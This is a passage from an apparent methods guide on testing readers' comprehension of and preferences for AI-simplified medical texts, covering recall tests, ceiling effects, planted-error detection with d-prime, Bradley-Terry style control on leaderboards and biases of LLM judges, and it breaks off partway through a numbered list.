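Evaluators should assign versions to readers at random, and nobody should read two versions of the same text before answering, since the first could give away answers that the second leaves out. The number of readers needed depends on the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. If 50% of one version's readers and 60% of another's would answer the bleeding question correctly, an evaluator would need about 390 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 50% and 80%, about 40 per version would be enough.

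### Recall, ceiling effects and prior knowledge

Multiple-choice questions give hints. A reader of Version A who is asked "Which group had more serious bleeding?" learns that bleeding was an issue. A recall task, in which readers write down what they remember, avoids this, but the answers can still be scored against the wrong key. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, measured how much the wording of readers' answers overlapped with the summary they had just read. By that measure, a reader of Version A who wrote "it cuts heart attacks and is safe" would score well. It would be better to compare each answer with the list of source facts, give credit for each fact the reader needs, and count false statements separately.

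Recall tasks also need readers who are willing to write. In pilot studies, Guidroz and colleagues found that many paid survey participants gave answers too brief to score, so they switched to multiple choice. The pilots also showed that if readers could look back at a long text, a comprehension test could become a search task. Looking back is still realistic for a leaflet that patients keep at home, but the evaluator should take the text away before testing readers on instructions they have to remember.

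A test can also be so easy that readers score near the maximum whether the text is good or mediocre, which is known as a ceiling effect. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026) evaluated an app that uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to explain medical notes. Fifty-four people compared five invented notes with the app's explanations and answered 11 questions, such as which medicine the doctor had added. They got 583 of 594 answers right, or 98.1%. With only 11 wrong answers, at least 43 of the 54 people made no mistakes. A better explanation could have raised the score by less than two percentage points, and a somewhat worse one might have scored the same. Everyone also saw the original notes, and no group read the notes alone, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

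Lamb's questions also did not test for the problems that worried the experts. Fifteen reviewers, mostly healthcare professionals and medical writers, each assessed ten of the app's explanations. They raised a safety concern in 19 of 150 evaluations, most often that the wording could make a condition seem less serious than it was. A reader who knows the name of a new medicine and the date of the next appointment may still underestimate the illness.

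A pilot with 20 or 30 readers will usually show whether scores are too close to the maximum. The evaluator can then replace the easiest questions, except those about serious risks. If 95% of readers correctly answer a question about the risk of bleeding, it won't help to rank two systems, but the hospital still needs to know that 5% missed it.

Prior knowledge also inflates scores. If the drug in the trial were aspirin, many people would know that it can cause bleeding and would answer correctly after reading Version A. Guidroz and colleagues therefore excluded people with a background in the subject of the texts, and the Galway team planned to exclude people with health training or experience.

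Asking people how much they already know about a topic is a weaker safeguard against questions that test prior knowledge. In the study by Guo and colleagues, 53% of participants who had never encountered the topic answered all three questions correctly, compared with 21% of those who called themselves experts. The self-described experts tended to spend less time on the task, so some may have been clicking through. It is more reliable to give the questions to a small group who have not read any version of the text. If most of them answer a question correctly, it mainly tests what people already knew.

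### Simplified texts compared with originals

The largest of these studies compared simplified texts with their originals. Guidroz and colleagues at Google used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to simplify 31 short excerpts from six subject areas. They had developed the prompt over 824 rounds of automatic revision. In each round, other Gemini models scored the simplified texts for readability and for information lost, added or distorted.

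They then randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the originals, the simplified texts or both. Each person read excerpts from one subject and answered two five-option questions about each excerpt. Only half of the groups could look back at the text while answering.

Among those who could look back, readers of the originals answered 44.3% of questions correctly and readers of the simplified texts 48.2%. The gain was 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.3. Most of it came from one subject:

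| Subject | Gain with simplified text (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Biomedical research articles | 14.6 |
| Finance | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 |
| Law | 3.5 |

The other two subjects, biology and literature/philosophy, must have averaged a loss of about 2 points for the overall gain to be 3.9 points. Without the biomedical articles, the average gain would have been just under 2 points. Taking the text away lowered scores by up to about 9 points, but the overall advantage of the simplified versions stayed at about 4 points.

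Readers gained the most, 38 points, on a question about what a disease does to the lungs. The original text used phrases such as "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma", while Gemini's version described damage to the lung tissue and widespread scarring. Replacing unfamiliar words helps a great deal when they are the only obstacle to finding the answer, but a tax guide or a novel may be hard for other reasons.

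Readers' confidence rose significantly in five subjects, including biology and literature/philosophy, where comprehension did not improve on average. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension. For a hospital, this matters more than the small average gain in comprehension, because a patient who feels sure is less likely to ask questions.

Readers of the simplified texts still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing alone. The researchers suspect that paid participants hurried, which would lower scores in every group without favouring one. On some questions, people did worse after reading the simplified version, and the researchers can't say whether this was chance or a distortion in the text. An evaluator who sees such a drop should check the sentence containing the answer against the source.

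### Equal ratings but unequal comprehension

To find out which of two plain texts readers understand better, a study has to compare them with each other, not just with the technical original. Guo and colleagues did this with 50 biomedical abstracts that already had plain language summaries written by people. GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote six more summaries of each abstract, each from a different prompt. Four prompts each stressed one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), the fifth stressed all four, and the sixth stressed none.

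The readers were 150 crowdworkers in the United States without medical training. They didn't know who or what had written each summary. For each summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and main results, and rated the summary for simplicity and coherence. The questions were the same for all seven versions. After a recall task, readers saw the summary next to the abstract and rated the summary's informativeness, background information and faithfulness. The researchers collected 1,346 complete responses.

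Readers rated the GPT-4 summaries much like the human ones. The only significant difference was that they gave the informativeness version a lower score for background information. All six GPT-4 versions scored as easier to read than the human summaries on standard readability formulas. Yet people answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries, a difference that a team relying on ratings alone would have missed.

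The prompts did little to change how readers saw the summaries. The version GPT-4 wrote when told to be simple received the lowest simplicity ratings. Recall scores did not differ significantly either, although Guo and colleagues cite recall in their discussion as further evidence in favor of the human summaries.

The source of the questions affects how much this result counts against GPT-4. Guo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, write the questions and then reviewed them, but they don't state whether the model worked from the abstract or from the human summary. GPT-4 had only the abstract, so if the questions came from the human summary, some may have required information that GPT-4 lacked. The human summaries were also shorter, and readers could look at them while answering, so the answers may have been easier to find.

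Data quality is a smaller worry. Only 459 of the 1,346 responses remained when the researchers removed people who failed an attention question or were unusually fast or slow, but they compared the seven versions using the full set. Careless answers add noise, which is more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

The finding that readers can understand similarly rated summaries differently well is therefore stronger than the finding that people write better summaries than GPT-4. Neither finding shows whether readers understood risks, because none of the three questions was specifically about harms or uncertainty.

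Guo and colleagues also tried ten automatic measures as substitutes for the test. In the stricter set of responses, only QAEval, a question-answering metric, significantly predicted comprehension, while BERTScore and the older word-matching scores did not. QAEval can't replace testing readers, because its link to comprehension was weak.

### AI summaries of Cochrane reviews

Two teams compared ChatGPT's summaries of Cochrane reviews with the published ones, but only one tested comprehension. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025), ChatGPT-4o summarised 18 reviews from their abstracts in December 2024. Eleven lay people and two members of a Cochrane editorial group, both co-authors of the study, rated both sets of summaries without knowing who had written them. The median readability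 rating was 10 out of 10 for ChatGPT's summaries and 8 for the human ones. For how well they informed the reader, the medians were 9 and 8. Raters considered ChatGPT's summaries good enough to publish in 64% of assessments, compared with 36% for the human ones.

The researchers deliberately left any errors in ChatGPT's text and gave readers no comprehension questions, so we can't tell from the ratings whether these summaries would have shown the same gap as those in the study by Guo and colleagues. The two Cochrane members also used a checklist, which gives some indication of how the summaries handled uncertainty. They judged that the summary described the limitations of the evidence well enough in 64% of assessments of ChatGPT's versions and 36% of assessments of the human ones.

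The Galway team did test comprehension, but experts had corrected the AI summaries before readers saw them. Devane, Pope and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in advance in *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*. A model would draft each AI summary, experts would check it over up to three rounds, and a member of the public would review the result. All participants would read summaries of the same three reviews, in random order. The team would discard responses completed in under ten minutes, which is too little time to read three summaries and answer the questions attentively.

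Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) published the results under the same title. In September 2025 they randomised 465 adults and analysed 453. Average comprehension was 88.9% for the summaries drafted with ChatGPT and 89.0% for the human ones. The team had decided beforehand to accept a shortfall of up to 10 percentage points. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.9 to 2.0 points, well within that limit. Trust ratings were also similar, at 3.98 and 3.91 out of 5.

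The result supports the whole procedure, including the expert checks, but provides little evidence of what ChatGPT would achieve alone. The checkers found and corrected numerical errors before the trial began.

The Galway trial has other limits. Average scores were near 89%, which left little room for one group to do better. Participants had to rate their own English reading at 7 out of 10 or higher, so the trial didn't include the people who most need plain language. It also used only three reviews, a small sample of what Cochrane publishes.

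### Personalised summaries

In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested summaries that a model adapts to each reader. Fifty lay people read expert-written summaries of three Cochrane reviews. For three other reviews, they first asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract, and the chatbot then used the conversation to write a personalised summary. After each summary, the readers answered questions and rated it on nine qualities.

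Comprehension scores averaged 9.03 out of 12 with the expert-written summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a gain of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personalised summaries and 13 scored lower. All nine ratings also rose, including simplicity (from 4.21 to 4.50 out of 5) and perceived faithfulness (from 4.05 to 4.28).

Unlike the crowdworkers who read GPT-4's summaries, these readers preferred the version they also understood better, but the experiment can't show that personalisation improved their understanding. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice with this kind of question may have helped them later. Chan and colleagues found no clear sign of learning within either half, and they attribute the improvement between halves to the new format. That is plausible, but a group that took the halves in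 reverse order would have settled it. The personalised summaries were also shorter (285 words on average, compared with 398), and readers had already discussed the abstract with a chatbot, so some may have learned the answers from that conversation.

GPT-4o wrote ten questions for each abstract, all of which a reader could answer from the plain language summary alone, and medical annotators chose four. That summary was probably the expert-written one. If so, the questions favoured the experts' versions, which makes the gain more impressive, but no question could cover a harm that the expert-written summary had left out. Ten of the 50 people had perfect scores with the personalised summaries, so the test may have been too easy to measure the full gain.

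Eight of the 13 people who did worse lost only one point. Chan and colleagues read the conversations of the other five and found some worrying cases:

- One reader asked about programmes to improve diet and exercise in childcare. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, although the review had found little or no effect. The reader then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions.
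- Another asked only for definitions of rating scales and types of antidepressant, and later missed questions about results and side effects.
- In a conversation about cough medicines, the chatbot stressed that doctors recommend them for children over two. The test asked about safety in children *under* two, and the reader picked the older group.

These five people had averaged 11 out of 12 with the expert-written summaries, so their scores were likely to fall somewhat anyway. Still, the first case shows how an added explanation can mislead a reader even if every statement in it is true of programmes in general.

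In separate automatic tests, Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries with and without information about the reader. They tried six ways of personalising, such as giving the model the reader's survey answers or examples from similar readers. GPT-5.2 then judged whether the abstract supported each claim (faithfulness) and whether medical literature supported each added explanation (factual correctness). A score of 1 means full support:

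| Model | Faithfulness, not personalised | Faithfulness, with survey answers | Added explanations, not personalised | Added explanations, with survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.642 | 0.509 |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.940 | 0.671 | 0.515 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.606 | 0.505 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.628 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.919 | 0.865 | 0.596 | 0.456 |

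All six methods lowered both scores for all five models. The faithfulness score usually fell by only a few hundredths, and the score for added explanations fell more. The explanation scores probably exaggerate the number of false statements, because the judge had only five short passages from the literature for each claim, and the relevant passage may not have been among them. On a sample of 77 claims, though, the judge's verdicts matched the majority of three medical annotators 91% of the time.

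Participants had read different summaries from these, so we can't conclude that people understood more from less accurate text. But the possibility is serious enough that anyone who personalises summaries should check their accuracy separately. A comprehension test with an answer key based on the source would reveal an error only if one of its questions covered it.

### Do ratings predict comprehension?

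Two studies seem to conflict on whether ratings are related to comprehension. Guo and colleagues found that all five ratings predicted comprehension, with perceived faithfulness the strongest predictor. Chan and colleagues found that no rating had a correlation with comprehension beyond 0.08 in either direction, which is practically zero.

Sample size could explain much of this difference. Guo and colleagues found a weak link. In their stricter set of responses, a rating one standard deviation higher went with about 4 to 5 percentage points more correct answers. Scores on a three-question test typically vary by around 30 points from one reading to the next, so this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.15. Chan and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.08 with only 50 people, which is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.35, so they could easily have missed a link as weak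 as the one in the larger study.

Both findings could be true, because the two teams also compared different things. Guo and colleagues adjusted for each reader's general level of comprehension, so their result mostly reflects whether people understood a summary better when they rated it higher. Chan and colleagues tested whether people who gave higher ratings also scored higher than other people. Suppose one reader gives nearly everything a 5 and another gives nearly everything a 3. Each might best understand the texts they rated highest, even if the generous reader understands no more overall than the strict one.

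High scores in the smaller study may also have hidden a link between ratings and test results. Readers gave every personalised quality an average rating above 4, and many did very well on the test, so neither measure had much room to vary. In the larger study, careless crowdworkers could have created the link by both rating summaries low and answering badly, but it was no weaker after the researchers removed the most suspicious responses.

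An evaluator usually wants to know whether readers better understand the version with the higher average rating. The evidence is mixed. With personalised summaries, ratings and comprehension rose together. With GPT-4's summaries, comprehension differed but ratings hardly did. In the Google study, confidence rose even in subjects where average comprehension did not. A correlation of 0.15 means that ratings account for about 2% of the variation in test scores, far too little for them to replace the test.

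## Running a preference study that keeps accuracy separate

If a hospital has two accurate leaflets that patients understand equally well, it can only find out which one patients prefer by asking them. Their ratings can't replace a comprehension test, and most of the design choices in a preference study help evaluators avoid mistaking preference for evidence of accuracy.

### Who rates what

In *Simplify-This*, Cohen, Bul and colleagues (2026) ran a small preference study with several features worth copying. They compared sentences simplified by small open models from 2020 to 2022, such as BART and Flan-T5, that were either given extra training on simplified text or only prompted. Thirteen raters each judged 20 pairs. The order was random, raters couldn't see which method had produced which version, and they could answer "same". Overall, they preferred the models with extra training.

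However, the raters also saw the source and gave one overall verdict on which simplification was better. Someone who found one version clearer and the other more faithful had to decide how much each quality counted, and their vote doesn't show what they decided. It is better to ask separate questions and put each one to people who can answer it:

| Question | Who answers | Do they see the source? |
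|---|---|---|
| Is the text clear, and is the tone right? | Intended readers | No |
| Which version would you rather receive? | Intended readers | No |
| How accurate do you think it is? | Intended readers, reported only as perceived accuracy | No |
| Is each claim faithful, and is anything serious missing? | Experts | Yes |

Patients rarely read the source in real life, so showing it to them changes the task. An evaluator who wants to know whether the source would change readers' minds should show it only after they have given their first answers.

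The panel also has to match the intended readers in how much they already know. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) had US crowdworkers read summaries of ten research papers at three levels of difficulty, the hardest made up of sentences from the paper itself. In one of its three studies, GPT-3 wrote the two easier versions in 2022. People who had never heard of the topic rated the easiest version 1.6 points easier to read than the paper's own sentences, on a five-point scale. People who knew the topic best rated all the versions about the same. A panel of well-informed volunteers might therefore rate two leaflets as equally easy to read when a newly diagnosed patient would find one much harder.

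Readers may also rate text they haven't read. August and colleagues put each part of a summary under a heading that participants had to click to open. Across their studies, the section on the paper's limitations accounted for 25% of all skipped sections, more than any of the other four. Participants still rated the summary as a whole. If a leaflet puts its risks under a separate heading, an evaluator should record which readers opened that section, or show all the text at once.

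### Blinding, order and length

Neither panel should know who or what wrote a text. The physicians who judged online medical answers gave the AI answers much lower accuracy ratings when they knew an AI had written them. Removing the label may not be enough, because bullet points, bold type and emojis can also reveal an AI system. The evaluator should give all versions the same layout. At the end, the evaluator should ask raters to guess which versions a person wrote, and treat the blinding as failed if most guess correctly.

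Each pair should appear in both orders equally often. If readers rate versions one after another, the sequence should vary too, because people improve at a task with practice and then tire of it. August and colleagues randomised both the papers and the order of the difficulty levels.

Readers need a way to say that they have no preference, but some will choose a winner anyway. On LMArena, a public website now called Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for one or call a tie. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 of these votes from April to July 2025. More than 1,000 of the prompts were just greetings, such as "hi there", and the two replies often hardly differed. Voters still named a winner in 79% of these comparisons. An evaluator can measure this noise by including a few pairs that differ only in a neutral word or two.

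Length is harder to deal with because shorter texts often leave things out. In the GPT-3 study, the easiest versions averaged 259 words and kept 42% of the separate pieces of information in the paper's sentences. Readers rated them 0.54 points easier to read than the originals. In a later study, August and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to explain every detail instead of removing it. The easiest versions averaged 1,005 words and kept 98% of the information, but their advantage shrank to 0.17 points and was no longer significant. Readers may have disliked the length or the extra detail, but the two studies also used different models and readers, so the cause is unclear.

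Version A of the drug trial summary is shorter than Version B and leaves out the bleeding, so readers who prefer it may only like its brevity. An evaluator can separate the effect of length from the effect of the omission by adding harmless facts to Version A, such as the number of people in the trial and the city where it took place, until both texts are equally long. They should also test the texts at their original lengths, because patients would receive those versions.

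### Removing faulty texts first

Before readers saw GPT-3's summaries, a researcher on August's team checked them for incorrect information. The summaries had 120 passages, made up of a title and five sections at two levels of difficulty for each of ten papers. Fourteen passages (12%) had errors, and the researcher replaced each with another GPT-3 output after looking at an average of 2.4 alternatives. The GPT-3.5 Turbo passages had no factual errors.

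This was a sensible precaution, since the team wanted to study difficulty and had no reason to give people false information. But because the texts had no known errors left, the ratings can't show whether these readers would have rated texts with errors lower, ignored the errors or even liked them, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. The study by Stephan and colleagues, who also checked their texts first, has the same limitation.

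Leaving the 14 passages in wouldn't have been enough either, because participants rated whole summaries, and one false statement would have had to affect their opinion of six passages. The faulty passages also had no correct versions to compare them with, so a low rating might have been due to a dull topic.

The check removed false statements but not omissions, so the study shows that people with little knowledge of a topic gave good ratings to texts that had lost more than half of their information. But nobody graded how serious the omissions were, so we don't know whether those readers would also have liked a text that left out a serious risk.

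Evaluators who filter texts should report how many they removed and state that the ratings describe the model and the checker together. They can also keep the rejected texts for a separate experiment, which needs ethical approval and should use invented drugs and patients rather than a participant's own condition. Before participants leave, evaluators should tell them which statements were false.

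### Do readers notice planted errors?

The planted-error test for metrics and expert checkers also works for readers. The evaluator takes texts that experts have found accurate and plants one error in a copy of each. Each reader sees a mixture of clean and faulty texts, but never both versions of the same text, and says whether each one contains an error.

Suppose readers flag 30% of the faulty texts and 20% of the clean ones. The first figure alone would suggest that they catch almost a third of errors, but the second shows that they often flag texts that have nothing wrong with them. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the ability to spot errors from a general readiness to report them. Its usual measure is called d-prime:

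d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty texts that readers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean texts they flag. The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. Since z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ = −0.52 − (−0.84) = 0.32.

The idea behind the formula is that every text arouses some suspicion, and a reader flags the text if that suspicion passes a personal threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for clean texts and another for faulty texts. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d-prime of 0, readers can't tell faulty texts from clean ones. At 0.32, the curves overlap so much that a reader shown a faulty and a clean text side by side would pick the faulty one only about 59% of the time,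 compared with 50% for guessing. At 2, the figure would be 92%.

Suppose a second panel flags 60% of the faulty texts and 47% of the clean ones. It catches twice as many errors as the first panel, but its d-prime is 0.33, almost the same as before. These readers are more willing to flag any text, but hardly any better at telling faulty texts from clean ones.

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of AI systems that check medical notes for errors. A model that always answers "error" can score well without detecting anything. On a batch of 90 faulty notes and 10 correct ones, for example, it would be right 90% of the time. The paper proposes testing models on matched pairs of notes, one faulty and one correct, because a model that gives the same answer every time will get one note in each pair wrong.

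A small test can't reliably distinguish a small d-prime from zero. With 100 judgments of faulty texts and 100 of clean ones, the 95% confidence interval for a d-prime of 0.32 would run from about −0.06 to 0.70. An evaluator would need about 290 judgments of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, and more if each reader judges many texts.

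A study should report results separately for each type of error, since omissions are especially hard to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether LLM judges noticed when facts were deleted from clinical notes. One of the best set-ups caught 24.6% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the clean notes. Another caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. By the formula above, d-prime is about 1.2 for both, so the second set-up seems to have had a lower threshold for flagging notes rather than a better ability to detect omissions. In an earlier study cited there, physicians who reviewed notes without the source document caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. Patients don't have the source either, and they lack medical training, so they will probably do worse.

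The clinical-notes research also gives two reasons to treat planted errors with caution:

- Planted errors again seemed easier to spot than natural ones. For false statements, the same judge scored 0.939 on pairs that the researchers had constructed and 0.827 on pairs with errors curated by physicians.
- "Clean" depends on the standard. Between a lenient and a strict definition of a reportable error, the share of real notes that contained one rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. If the clean copies haven't passed a strict check, some of the false alarms may be correct.

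Asking people to look for errors makes them read more carefully than they normally would. Readers should therefore state their preferences before they hear about errors, or the evaluator should use a separate group for each task.

### Crossing accuracy with style

A reader may notice an error and still choose the text that contains it, because something else about the text matters more to them. To find out how much accuracy and style each contribute, an evaluator can write every text in four versions, which cover each combination of the two. This is called a two-by-two design. For the bleeding result in the drug trial, the versions could be:

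| | Plain style | Warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "Serious bleeding: 20 of 1,000 people on the drug, 10 of 1,000 on placebo." | "You may be wondering about side effects. Out of 1,000 people, 20 had serious bleeding on the drug and 10 on placebo." |
| Inaccurate | "Serious bleeding: 10 of 1,000 people on the drug, 10 of 1,000 on placebo." | "You may be wondering about side effects. Out of 1,000 people, 10 had serious bleeding on the drug and 10 on placebo." |

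The same error appears in both styles, and adding it doesn't change the style. The warm versions are longer, so "style" includes length in this example. If that matters, the evaluator can pad the plain versions.

In this design, it is better to vary features that can be changed without changing the facts, such as warmth, layout or sentence length. Assertiveness is a poor choice because readers prefer assertive text, but making text more assertive often changes the claim. For example, "the drug prevents heart attacks" is more assertive than "the drug may prevent heart attacks", but also less faithful to the trial.

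Suppose that when two versions differ only in accuracy, readers choose the accurate one 55% of the time. When they differ only in style, readers choose the warm one 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to analyse paired comparisons, can turn these percentages into coefficients that are easy to combine. It gives each text a strength and assumes that the difference between two strengths equals the logarithm of the odds that the stronger text wins:

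- Accuracy: ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20
- Style: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

When readers choose between a warm, inaccurate text and a plain, accurate one, subtracting the accuracy effect from the warmth effect gives the warm text a net advantage of 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. This corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.65), or about 0.66. Readers would choose the inaccurate text about two thirds of the time, even though they slightly prefer accuracy.

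| Comparison | Difference in strength | First text wins |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate against inaccurate, same style | 0.20 | 55% |
| Warm against plain, same accuracy | 0.85 | 70% |
| Warm and accurate against plain and inaccurate | 1.05 | 74% |
| Warm and inaccurate against plain and accurate | 0.65 | 66% |

The third row shows how an ordinary preference study can mislead. If the accurate text were also the warmer one, it would win 74% of comparisons, mostly because of its style. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that readers are good at recognising accuracy.

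The arithmetic holds only if the effects are additive, meaning that accuracy affects preference as much in warm texts as in plain ones. But a warm tone could distract readers from the number of bleeds. They might then prefer the accurate text in 55% of comparisons between plain texts but only 50% between warm ones. If they still preferred the warm text in 70% of comparisons between accurate texts, they would choose the warm, inaccurate text over the plain, accurate one 70% of the time, rather than the predicted 66%. The evaluator should therefore include that comparison in the study and use the model's prediction only as a check.

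Small effects again require many judgments. An evaluator needs about 780 comparisons in which the reader chose a winner to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split, and about 75 for a 66% preference. These figures assume independent comparisons, so a study in which each reader judges ten pairs needs more. It also needs many different source texts, or the result may be true only of the texts tested. Ties don't fit into the basic model, so the evaluator should report their number separately.

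### Votes and style control on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards use the same model on a much larger scale, but without matched texts. The French government runs one called compar:IA, which opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. A visitor types any question, reads two anonymous answers side by side and votes. The site then reveals which models wrote them. In their paper *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn that answers may win because they are longer, more confident or more conversational, or contain more emojis, even when a shorter or more cautious answer is just as informative. They consider this bias inherent in open-ended questions and hard to separate from genuine preference.

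Termignon and colleagues know the data well, but they did not measure the effect, so this is an informed warning and not an experimental result. They add that comparing two answers may not reveal whether either is factually complete, and that some voters may not read both. They also cite research in which the opening of an answer disproportionately influenced preferences. That would put Version B at a disadvantage, since it mentions the bleeding last.

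Some leaderboards try to correct for this bias with a method known as style control. They add measurable features of the two answers, usually length and formatting such as headings, bold type and lists, to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds that X beats Y = (strength of X − strength of Y) + c × (style of X − style of Y)

Software estimates the strengths and the style coefficient c from all the votes together. The leaderboard then ranks the models by strength alone, as if all their answers had the same length and formatting.

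In the invented example, suppose one model always writes warm, inaccurate texts and another always writes plain, accurate ones. The first wins 66% of the votes. If style control measured warmth perfectly, it would remove the 0.85 due to style and leave a difference of −0.20, so the first model's adjusted share would fall to 45% and the more accurate model would come first.

But this only works because these readers slightly prefer accuracy when style is equal. If they couldn't see the error, the accurate version would win 50% of comparisons within a style, and the two models would tie after style control, even though one model's readers wouldn't learn that serious bleeding doubled. Adjusting preferences for length and formatting can't add information that the voters never had.

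In practice, the correction is also incomplete. Counting words and bullet points doesn't capture warmth, confidence or reassurance. And if the short answers in the data usually leave out risks, the model can't separate the effect of brevity on votes from the effect of omitting risks. Doing so requires both short texts that include the risks and long texts that don't, which a two-by-two design guarantees.

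Mathematics questions are one of the few kinds where leaderboard votes can be compared with the truth. Jung and colleagues kept the 2,773 of 8,035 mathematics prompts from LMArena that had a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each response was correct, and the researchers analysed the 2,143 pairs on which the two judges agreed. Exactly one answer was correct in 23% of these pairs, or about 490, and voters picked the correct answer as the winner in 74% of them.

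Voters chose the wrong answer at most 26% of the time, and possibly less often, because they could also declare a tie. Jung and colleagues don't say whether the correct answer's 74% is a share of all votes or only of votes with a winner. If it includes ties and, for example, half of the remaining 26% were ties, then voters chose the wrong answer 13% of the time, and the correct answer won 85% of the votes with a winner. If it excludes ties, the wrong answer won 26% of the votes with a winner.

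The 74% also leaves out the largest group, the 67% of pairs in which both answers were correct. Voters still named a winner in 56% of these pairs, presumably for reasons other than the final answer. Of the winning answers, 50% were concise and 48% were elaborate (some counted as both or neither), so no single style explains the voters' choices.

Voters clearly reward correctness in mathematics, but 74% probably overstates its effect, because the correct answers may also have been better written. People who ask a mathematics question can often check the result, yet Jung and colleagues still found mistaken votes on discount rates, taxes and square roots. Accuracy is likely to be harder to judge in simplified medical texts, because patients have no similar way to check a figure such as how many people bled.

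### LLM judges in place of readers

Recruiting hundreds of readers is expensive, so many teams use an LLM judge to predict which version people would prefer. The judge needs to be tested separately on whether its choices match readers' preferences and whether it detects errors that readers miss. Results so far are mixed on both.

Recent LLM judges do well on simple factual questions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models judged whether 600 answers were accurate and were right 96.5% of the time on average. This is encouraging for checking individual claims, but judging an answer to a single question is much easier than judging a leaflet that has left something out.

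LLM judges' preferences partly resemble people's. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), assertiveness was among the best predictors of which text the judges preferred. Assertiveness alone predicted their choice 64.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% for readability. But the judges also tended to prefer texts that acknowledged limitations (58.5%), so they don't simply penalise caution. These are correlations, and an assertive text may also be detailed or well organised.

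Model judges can also have preferences that people don't share. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five models compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the code that produces headings, bold type and lists. Four of the five strongly preferred the markdown version. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The order of the texts had little effect on the choices, unlike in studies of older judges. Evaluators should therefore remove formatting before using a judge, because a model could otherwise win by adding bullet points.

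A judge can ignore style and still miss differences in substance. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports tests of judges that score research ideas. When researchers changed only the style, the scores of four general-purpose judges shifted considerably, yet these judges were poor at distinguishing ideas that differed in substance. Style affected clarity ratings most, which is understandable, but it also affected feasibility ratings, even though rewording an idea doesn't make it easier to carry out. A specialised reviewing model hardly reacted to style in one of the tests, but it also hardly reacted to substance.

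It is therefore better to measure a judge's weaknesses one at a time. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), researchers record four things for each judge:

- how often it picks an answer with a bullet point in front over the same answer without one
- how much its choice depends on which answer comes first
- whether it chooses the same answer when the labels change from A and B to 1 and 2
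- how often it picks a factual answer over an invented one

### Changing the answer but not the style

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used a design much like the two-by-two, with language in place of style. They gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions and told them to ignore language. In some trials only the correct answer was in English, and in others only the incorrect one was. A fair judge would be equally accurate in both kinds of trial. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was in English too, which means they favoured English answers regardless of correctness. When the question was in the other language, the bias varied from judge to judge.

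The team also tested whether judges simply prefer familiar wording. To measure familiarity without interference from style, they had GPT-4.1 write pairs of responses that differed only in the answer. They used these pairs to calculate how surprising each answer was to the judge, and found that familiarity explained only part of the preference for English.

An evaluator can use the same method to plant errors in simplified texts, but each pair needs checking by hand because a planted error can make a text contradict itself. Zhou and colleagues say this checking was not feasible for their pairs. In one of their examples, the question asked what makes an action "intrinsically permissible", and both responses ended with "regardless of its consequences". That ending fits the correct response, which said the action is permissible apart from its effects, but contradicts the incorrect one, which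 said it is permissible only because of its effects. A judge could reject the incorrect response as incoherent without knowing anything about ethics. Similarly, if an evaluator changes 20 bleeds to 10 but leaves in a later sentence about "the higher risk of bleeding", readers may notice the contradiction rather than the error.

### When several judges share a bias

Using more judges helps only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each judge's score equals the true quality of a text, plus one point for a confident tone, plus a random error with a standard deviation of two points. Averaging 16 judges reduces that standard deviation to half a point, which makes the score look more reliable, but the extra point for confidence remains.

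Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tackle this problem by modelling confounders, which here means influences other than quality that affect several judges at once. The version for numerical scores works like this:

1. Collect scores from all the judges on many texts.
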